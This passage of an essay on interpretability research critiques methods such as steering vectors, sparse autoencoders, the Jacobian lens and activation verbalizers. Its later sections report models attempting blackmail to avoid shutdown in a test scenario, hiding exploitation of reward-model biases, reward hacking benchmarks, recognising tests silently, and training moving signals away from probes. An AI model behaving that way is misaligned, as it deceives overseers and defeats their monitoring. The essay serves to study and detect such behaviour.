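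Different steering vectors can have the same effect on the output. In the two-unit network, where y = a, adding either (1, 0) or (1, 5) to the hidden state raises the output by 1 because y doesn't depend on b, so nobody could tell from the output which vector was added.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise this. For a small push, the change in the model's token scores is approximately αJv, where the matrix J records how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

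J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and there are infinitely many such vectors. The proof holds only within this linear approximation, and only if v₀ exists. It also needs the same v₀ to work for every prompt, although J varies between prompts.

The evidence that language models have many such directions is weaker than the paper suggests. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of these directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and found that only 57 to 139 dimensions varied much. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions in any model. Changing activations along a direction in which they don't normally vary can also have a large effect, as it does for the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' example. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between variation and effect.

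They also steered Llama and Qwen models toward traits such as formality, with and without an extra random vector perpendicular to v. Automatic classifiers gave similar trait scores either way, differing on average by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But an extra vector as long as v changed the token scores 54–105% as much as steering with v did, so it was not a v₀.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the extra vector changed the scores less than *replacing* v with a random vector did. One would expect this even if the extra vector were nothing special, because replacing v also removes v's effect. For formality in Llama, v moved the scores by 119.1 and the extra vector moved them by 64.4. If the two effects are unrelated, replacing v should move the scores by √(119.1² + 64.4²), or about 135, and the measured value was 136.6.

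The experiments show that many vectors give similar scores for a trait, not that they give the same output. Similar scores are enough to show that a vector can make the model more formal without necessarily being the model's representation of formality. A researcher can still identify the common effect Jv and the whole family of vectors that produce it. Looking inside the network can also narrow the family, because (1, 0) and (1, 5) leave different values in b.

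### Dictionaries that change between training runs

A sparse autoencoder finds features without a hypothesis about what they mean, but which features it finds depends partly on the random numbers it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these numbers. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, not a list of the features that the model uses.

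Mathematicians do have conditions under which a dictionary is unique. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most k features. *Spark* is the smallest number of features in the dictionary that can cancel out to zero when suitably scaled. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to judge autoencoders by how consistently they find the same features, cites the condition

spark > 2k

If two different combinations of at most k features gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k features that sums to zero, which the condition rules out. Each activation can therefore be written as only one such combination in a given dictionary. If the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the dictionary itself is unique, apart from the order and scale of its features.

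Real activations may not meet these conditions. If a model places the days of the year around a circle, one dictionary might have features for January, April, July and October, and another for February, May, August and November. Both describe every date as a mixture of at most two neighbouring features. The two sets of features are different, although both span the plane that contains the circle.

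Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each and counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. Deleting a given number of stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, which fire less often. Unstable features often responded to fragments of words.

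The unstable features of different runs occupied similar regions of activation space. This supports the idea that each run divides the same region in its own way, although the region is large, with an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often, and these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries.

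These results show that one autoencoder finding a feature is not enough to conclude that the feature is the network's own. A subspace may be identifiable even when its axes are not. A feature that recurs in nearly every run is a better candidate for one of the network's own features, but its recurrence shows only that the training method keeps finding it, since a spare copy like b would recur as reliably as a.

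### Why linear structure arises

If networks had to store information linearly, limiting maps to linear ones would be justified, not just convenient. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a transformer's architecture requires linear storage for much of what it computes. The unembedding matrix multiplies the final activation by fixed weights, and attention heads copy information with fixed matrices, so the same weights have to work in every context. If a model reads "France" from an activation in this way, it has to use the same direction whether the text mentions Paris or Marseille.

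In symbols, their theorem starts from a feature f that a fixed linear readout recovers in every context c:

w·h(c) = g(f(c))

The theorem's conclusion is that the relevant part of h lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context. Most of this is already in the premise, which assumes that one w works everywhere. The theorem explains why information used by a linear step must be linearly readable at that step, but it does not show that all information takes this form. Saurez and colleagues exclude features that act through non-linear steps, such as choosing where an attention head attends.

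The proof also does not determine the subspace. It splits h into a relevant part and a remainder that w ignores. Contrary to the proof's claim, this split is not unique. If w = (1, 0) and h = (2, 5), the relevant part could be (2, 0) or (2, 5), since w gives both a reading of 2. The argument determines the reading direction w, but not the direction along which the network writes the feature.

To test the theorem, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small non-linear network in place of the usual linear output. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe reached only about 20%. In other runs, the model arranged numbers around circles, and the probe succeeded. A non-linear output therefore permits both encodings that a linear probe can read and encodings that it can't. With a linear output, the answer has to be linearly readable at the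 last layer, which is also why the product code in Fel and colleagues' small network was useless there.

Training may matter as well as architecture. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) solves simplified models of training exactly and measures how closely a concept's directions align across contexts. In realistic networks, this alignment can rise and fall during training and seldom becomes perfect. A linear map is therefore a reasonable first hypothesis, but a good linear fit may miss part of the variable.

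### Accepting a class of descriptions

Some researchers would give up the demand for one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it predicts and controls behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, still want reasons to prefer one account to another, and cite the dispute over multiplying permutations as an example. They give particular weight to simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary, which they define as a local maximum of

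log P(data | explanation) − complexity

One test of an explanation is whether a small edit would improve its score. If so, the explanation fails. Two very different explanations can both pass, because each can score at least as well as every small variation of itself. The test therefore removes arbitrary details but does not guarantee a unique explanation. Simplicity also has several measures, such as the number of parts or the length of the description, and these can rank the same explanations differently.

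A researcher can also make the identity claim stricter. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition requires the network's variables to be divided into separate blocks, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for the remainder. The claim then includes where each variable is represented, although the blocks still depend on the coordinates.

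Descriptions in a class may be equivalent under every possible intervention or only on the tests that someone has run, and the difference matters. No experiment on a network can show that its residual stream "really" uses one rotated set of axes, because descriptions in different axes make the same predictions about every possible intervention once we translate between them. An identity claim can therefore leave the choice of axes open and still be complete. Rival circuits, steering vectors and alignment maps are often equivalent only on the tests that someone has run. In the two-unit network, "the output reads a" and "the output reads the average of a and b" make the same prediction for every ordinary input. If we set a to 1 and b to 0, however, the first predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts ½.

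## Signals read inside frontier models

The main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team is no longer a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

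One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's goals of detecting misbehaviour and finding its cause need different evidence. A decodable signal may be enough for detection, but to find the cause, researchers have to show which signals the model used.

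### Concepts a model is poised to put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. Like the tuned lens, it translates an earlier layer's activation before applying the model's last step, but the translation comes from the average effect of small changes at that layer on the end of the network:

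J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The derivative is a matrix that shows how each number in the final activation at position t′ changes with each number in the layer-ℓ activation at position t. The average is over 1,000 texts and every t′ at or after t. A high score for "spider" therefore means activations like this one tend to make the model output "spider" at position t or later. Each vocabulary token has one direction per layer, its row of WJ_ℓ.

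Pushing along a token's direction should, by definition, make the model more likely to say that token. A more informative test uses a concept that the model needs but never writes. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activation's "spider" and "ant" components and left everything perpendicular to those two directions unchanged, the answer became 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

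The "spider" direction might also contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer.

They also asked whether the rest of the activation carries the same concept. They built a vector for each concept without the lens, by comparing average activations, and approximated it with a sum of 16 or 25 lens directions. This sum accounted for only about 6–15% of the vector's variance. They then swapped this sum and the remainder separately in two tests. In one, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and the other used two-step questions.

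| What was swapped | New item among the top five outputs (%) | Two-step answer changed as predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88 | 60 |
| Part of the concept vector built from lens directions | 59 | 61 |
| Rest of the concept vector | 5 | 28 |
| Rest of the vector, with the concept's lens readings held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The last row shows a test for re-encoding, in which later layers write the new concept back into the lens directions. The rest of the vector had some effect on two-step answers, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers blocked re-encoding.

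This comparison favors the lens directions because the lens finds them by their average effect on the output. But a direction that promotes the word "ant" does not necessarily make the model answer with an ant's number of legs. The swaps are therefore good evidence for the role claim that, on the tested questions, these signals carry an unspoken intermediate result to the steps that need it.

### Readable in every task, used in some

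The same paper shows why this claim about a representation's role doesn't establish which representation the model uses for a given task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, followed by different tasks. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). After the same swap, the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

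The swap didn't change the passage's tokens, so the model may still have read the language from them. It may also have used a signal at the question that the lens doesn't capture. In either case, the lens signal at the question is not the network's complete encoding of the language.

A broader ablation gave similar results. At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to write. The most extensive version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The ablation reduced performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

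### Evaluation awareness and blackmail

Anthropic also used the lens on a safety test in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut the assistant down and is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional" from the middle layers and ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

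The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. The method partly accounts for the first change, because the removed directions promote words such as "fake" and "testing". The rise in blackmail attempts is harder to dismiss, because if the removal made no difference, the chance that all 13 would fall in the altered runs is at most about one in 8,000.

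The result supports a claim of use, since these directions together affected what the model did in this scenario. A role claim would be that they carry the judgment "this is a test". Evidence for that claim should include a control that removes the same number of unrelated lens directions, because general disruption might also lead to blackmail. The model still declined to blackmail in 93% of the altered runs, so its restraint did not depend only on suspecting a test.

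### Describing an activation in words

The J-lens returns single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper that Anthropic published in May, get whole paragraphs by training two language models together. Both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation in place of a word and describes it in text. The *reconstructor* sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards them for a small squared error, which the researchers report as

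FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Before this joint training, the researchers trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. Joint training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

Good reconstruction does not show that a description is true. If the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, and the reconstructor learned the same swap, reconstruction would be just as good even though all those descriptions would be wrong. The initial summaries and a penalty that discourages the text from drifting keep the words roughly to their ordinary meanings. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved.

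Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in the autoencoders they trained on Claude models. Paraphrasing the autoencoders' descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. These results don't establish that the descriptions are true, because a false statement can also survive translation. One description of a text about Korean royal records named a historical source that the text never mentions. The rate of false claims about the input was substantial, and it stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved.

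Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. These tests cover only claims about the input text, which are easier to check than claims about what the model suspects because anyone can read the text.

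### Whose knowledge is in the description?

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so its descriptions may include background knowledge or inferences of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could describe structure that isn't in the activation. Fel and colleagues similarly object that such reports "can reflect the reader's knowledge" instead of that of the model under study.

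One success reported in the autoencoder paper illustrates the problem. The researchers studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from invented research papers, about supposed biases in the *reward models* that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study, although the texts used to train the verbalizer never mentioned it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of this altered Haiku, so it could have remembered the study from Haiku's training.

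The description is useful to an auditor in either case, because the knowledge is somewhere in the model's weights. AI agents that investigated this model with the autoencoder sometimes found the root cause of its behaviour without access to its training data. One could test whether a particular *activation* contained the study by giving the same verbalizer activations from a version of Haiku that never saw the invented papers. If the verbalizer still named the study, the name would be coming from the verbalizer itself.

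Editing a description provides some causal evidence. Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description's theme from rabbits to mice, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the original activation. When the difference was scaled up enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time. Replacing the original activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme. Like other steering results, this shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the description is accurate.

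A verbalizer's descriptions can also suggest where to look for evidence that does not depend on trusting the verbalizer. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model wrote in it, and suggested that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers then found training examples that supported this explanation, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

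### How researchers corroborated the evaluation-awareness finding

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test but didn't write that it did. The autoencoder described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and the researchers counted a response as aware if an AI grader found a suspicion of testing in any of the 50 descriptions. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

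Nobody can observe directly what the model suspects, so the researchers made three changes that should raise or lower suspicion:

1. They compared evaluations with real use. Only 2 of 50 internal coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
2. They steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered awareness.
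3. They rewrote prompts to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

The first and third comparisons do not fully answer the objection about the verbalizer's knowledge. An activation may show that the text looks like an exam question, and the verbalizer may infer that this is a benchmark even if the model under study has not done so. In that case, making the prompt more realistic would also lower measured awareness. The steering result is stronger evidence because it ties the descriptions to a signal that the researchers found without the verbalizer.

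The three results support the claim that information about being tested can be decoded from the activations, though the model doesn't always write it down. They don't measure how strong any suspicion is. A response counts as aware if any of 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the total is very sensitive to rare errors. One false alarm per thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of responses. The measure can also miss awareness, and on the blackmail test it found less than the model had openly written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it only to compare evaluations or conditions.

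The ablation in Sonnet 4.5 adds evidence that the model uses the ablated signal. But that signal was found in a different model and by a different method than the suspicion read from Opus 4.6, so the ablation doesn't show that the suspicion affected Opus 4.6's answers.

### Probes for reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) examined three open-weight models on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. The researchers counted reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions as reward hacking, along with more obvious cheating.

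The researchers found the internal signal by comparing average activations on simple, synthetic code examples. To check what it represented, they looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. The results included a passage about computers designed to do well on speed tests and another about an image-processing system that hid information to cheat. The signal therefore seems to respond to gaming a measure in general, not just to a quirk of the code examples.

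Goodfire reports that its probes detect the signal effectively, catch cases that AI monitors reading the chain of thought miss, and generalize well beyond their training data. A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline when hacking is this common, because a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right 96% of the time in the case with the most hacking. The generalization result is more informative, because a probe that had learned only the peculiarities of its training examples should fail on new ones.

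The evidence supports the claim that the signal can be decoded from the models. The post's subtitle, which describes a signal that "accompanies reward hacking", fits this evidence better than the word "know" in the title. Showing that the models use the signal when they cheat would require changing it and measuring how often they then cheat.

### Training against a probe

A developer might also use such a probe during training by penalizing a model whenever the probe detects reward hacking. Fel and colleagues tested two ways to do this. In one, the probe's score affects only which outputs training encourages. In the other, gradients also flow through the score, so training directly changes the activations to lower the score.

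This kind of training suppressed reward hacking while preserving honest performance on the task. The original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient flowed through the score, but became much less reliable when gradients did. In that case, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model's activations could still detect the signal.

Much as a signal can change direction between layers, training can move it to a direction that the old probe doesn't read, and can adjust the later weights to match. Fel and colleagues call this *circumvention*, because the word doesn't imply that the network intends to hide anything.

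Linear refitting worked in most of their settings, including language models with up to 32 billion parameters that they had trained to be less sycophantic. It doesn't always work, as the nonlinear background signal in DINOv2 showed. It also requires new labelled examples, which may be scarce if training has made the behaviour rare. The developer might then have to use transcripts from an earlier version of the model.

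### When detection is enough

A decodable signal is enough to choose which cases a person should review, as long as the data resemble the data the developer used to test the detector. Even a spare copy like unit b would work, because the signal only has to accompany the behaviour reliably. The developer should measure missed cases and false alarms, and measure them again after further training or a change in the kind of task.

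Explaining a decision by a representation requires evidence that the model uses that representation. Anthropic applied the J-lens to a model that had learned to exploit coding tests, and the lens read out words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests. The workspace paper describes this as a representation of deceptive intent. But the same words were already prominent in an earlier version of the model, which had only been trained on documents about reward hacks and had not yet practised them. The words could therefore reflect an association between coding and cheating, and only an intervention could show whether the representation behind them affects the code the model writes.

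Editing a model requires even more, because someone who wants to remove hazardous knowledge must find every form in which the model can use it and avoid removing anything else. This comes close to the identity claim, though several signals may carry the knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make open-weight models forget dangerous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

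Concluding that something is absent because a detector finds nothing also requires the detector to be complete. The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, and it can miss even information that a single token could express. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt its average. Their revised lens, the J++ lens, more reliably shows the intermediate results that models use in their reasoning.

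In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) give an example of what a lens can miss. They studied two open-weight models that moved an agent through a grid, and trained probes to predict its next move from the written reasoning. They also measured the *loudness* of the direction signal, the log of the total probability that the J-lens gives to words about direction. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained at random positions was 75.1% accurate at the loudest positions and 65.5% accurate at random ones, compared with 25% for chance.

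Loudness is therefore a good guide to where a probe will work, and measuring it requires no labels. But when Dimofte and colleagues used the lens to choose among the four moves, it was right only 26.6% of the time at the loudest layer. Someone who relied on the lens alone could have concluded that the model had not yet represented its next move. Before relying on a detector's negative result, a developer should test the detector on cases where the signal is known to be present, including cases where it is weak. Han and colleagues did this by adding a weak answer signal to a model's activations.
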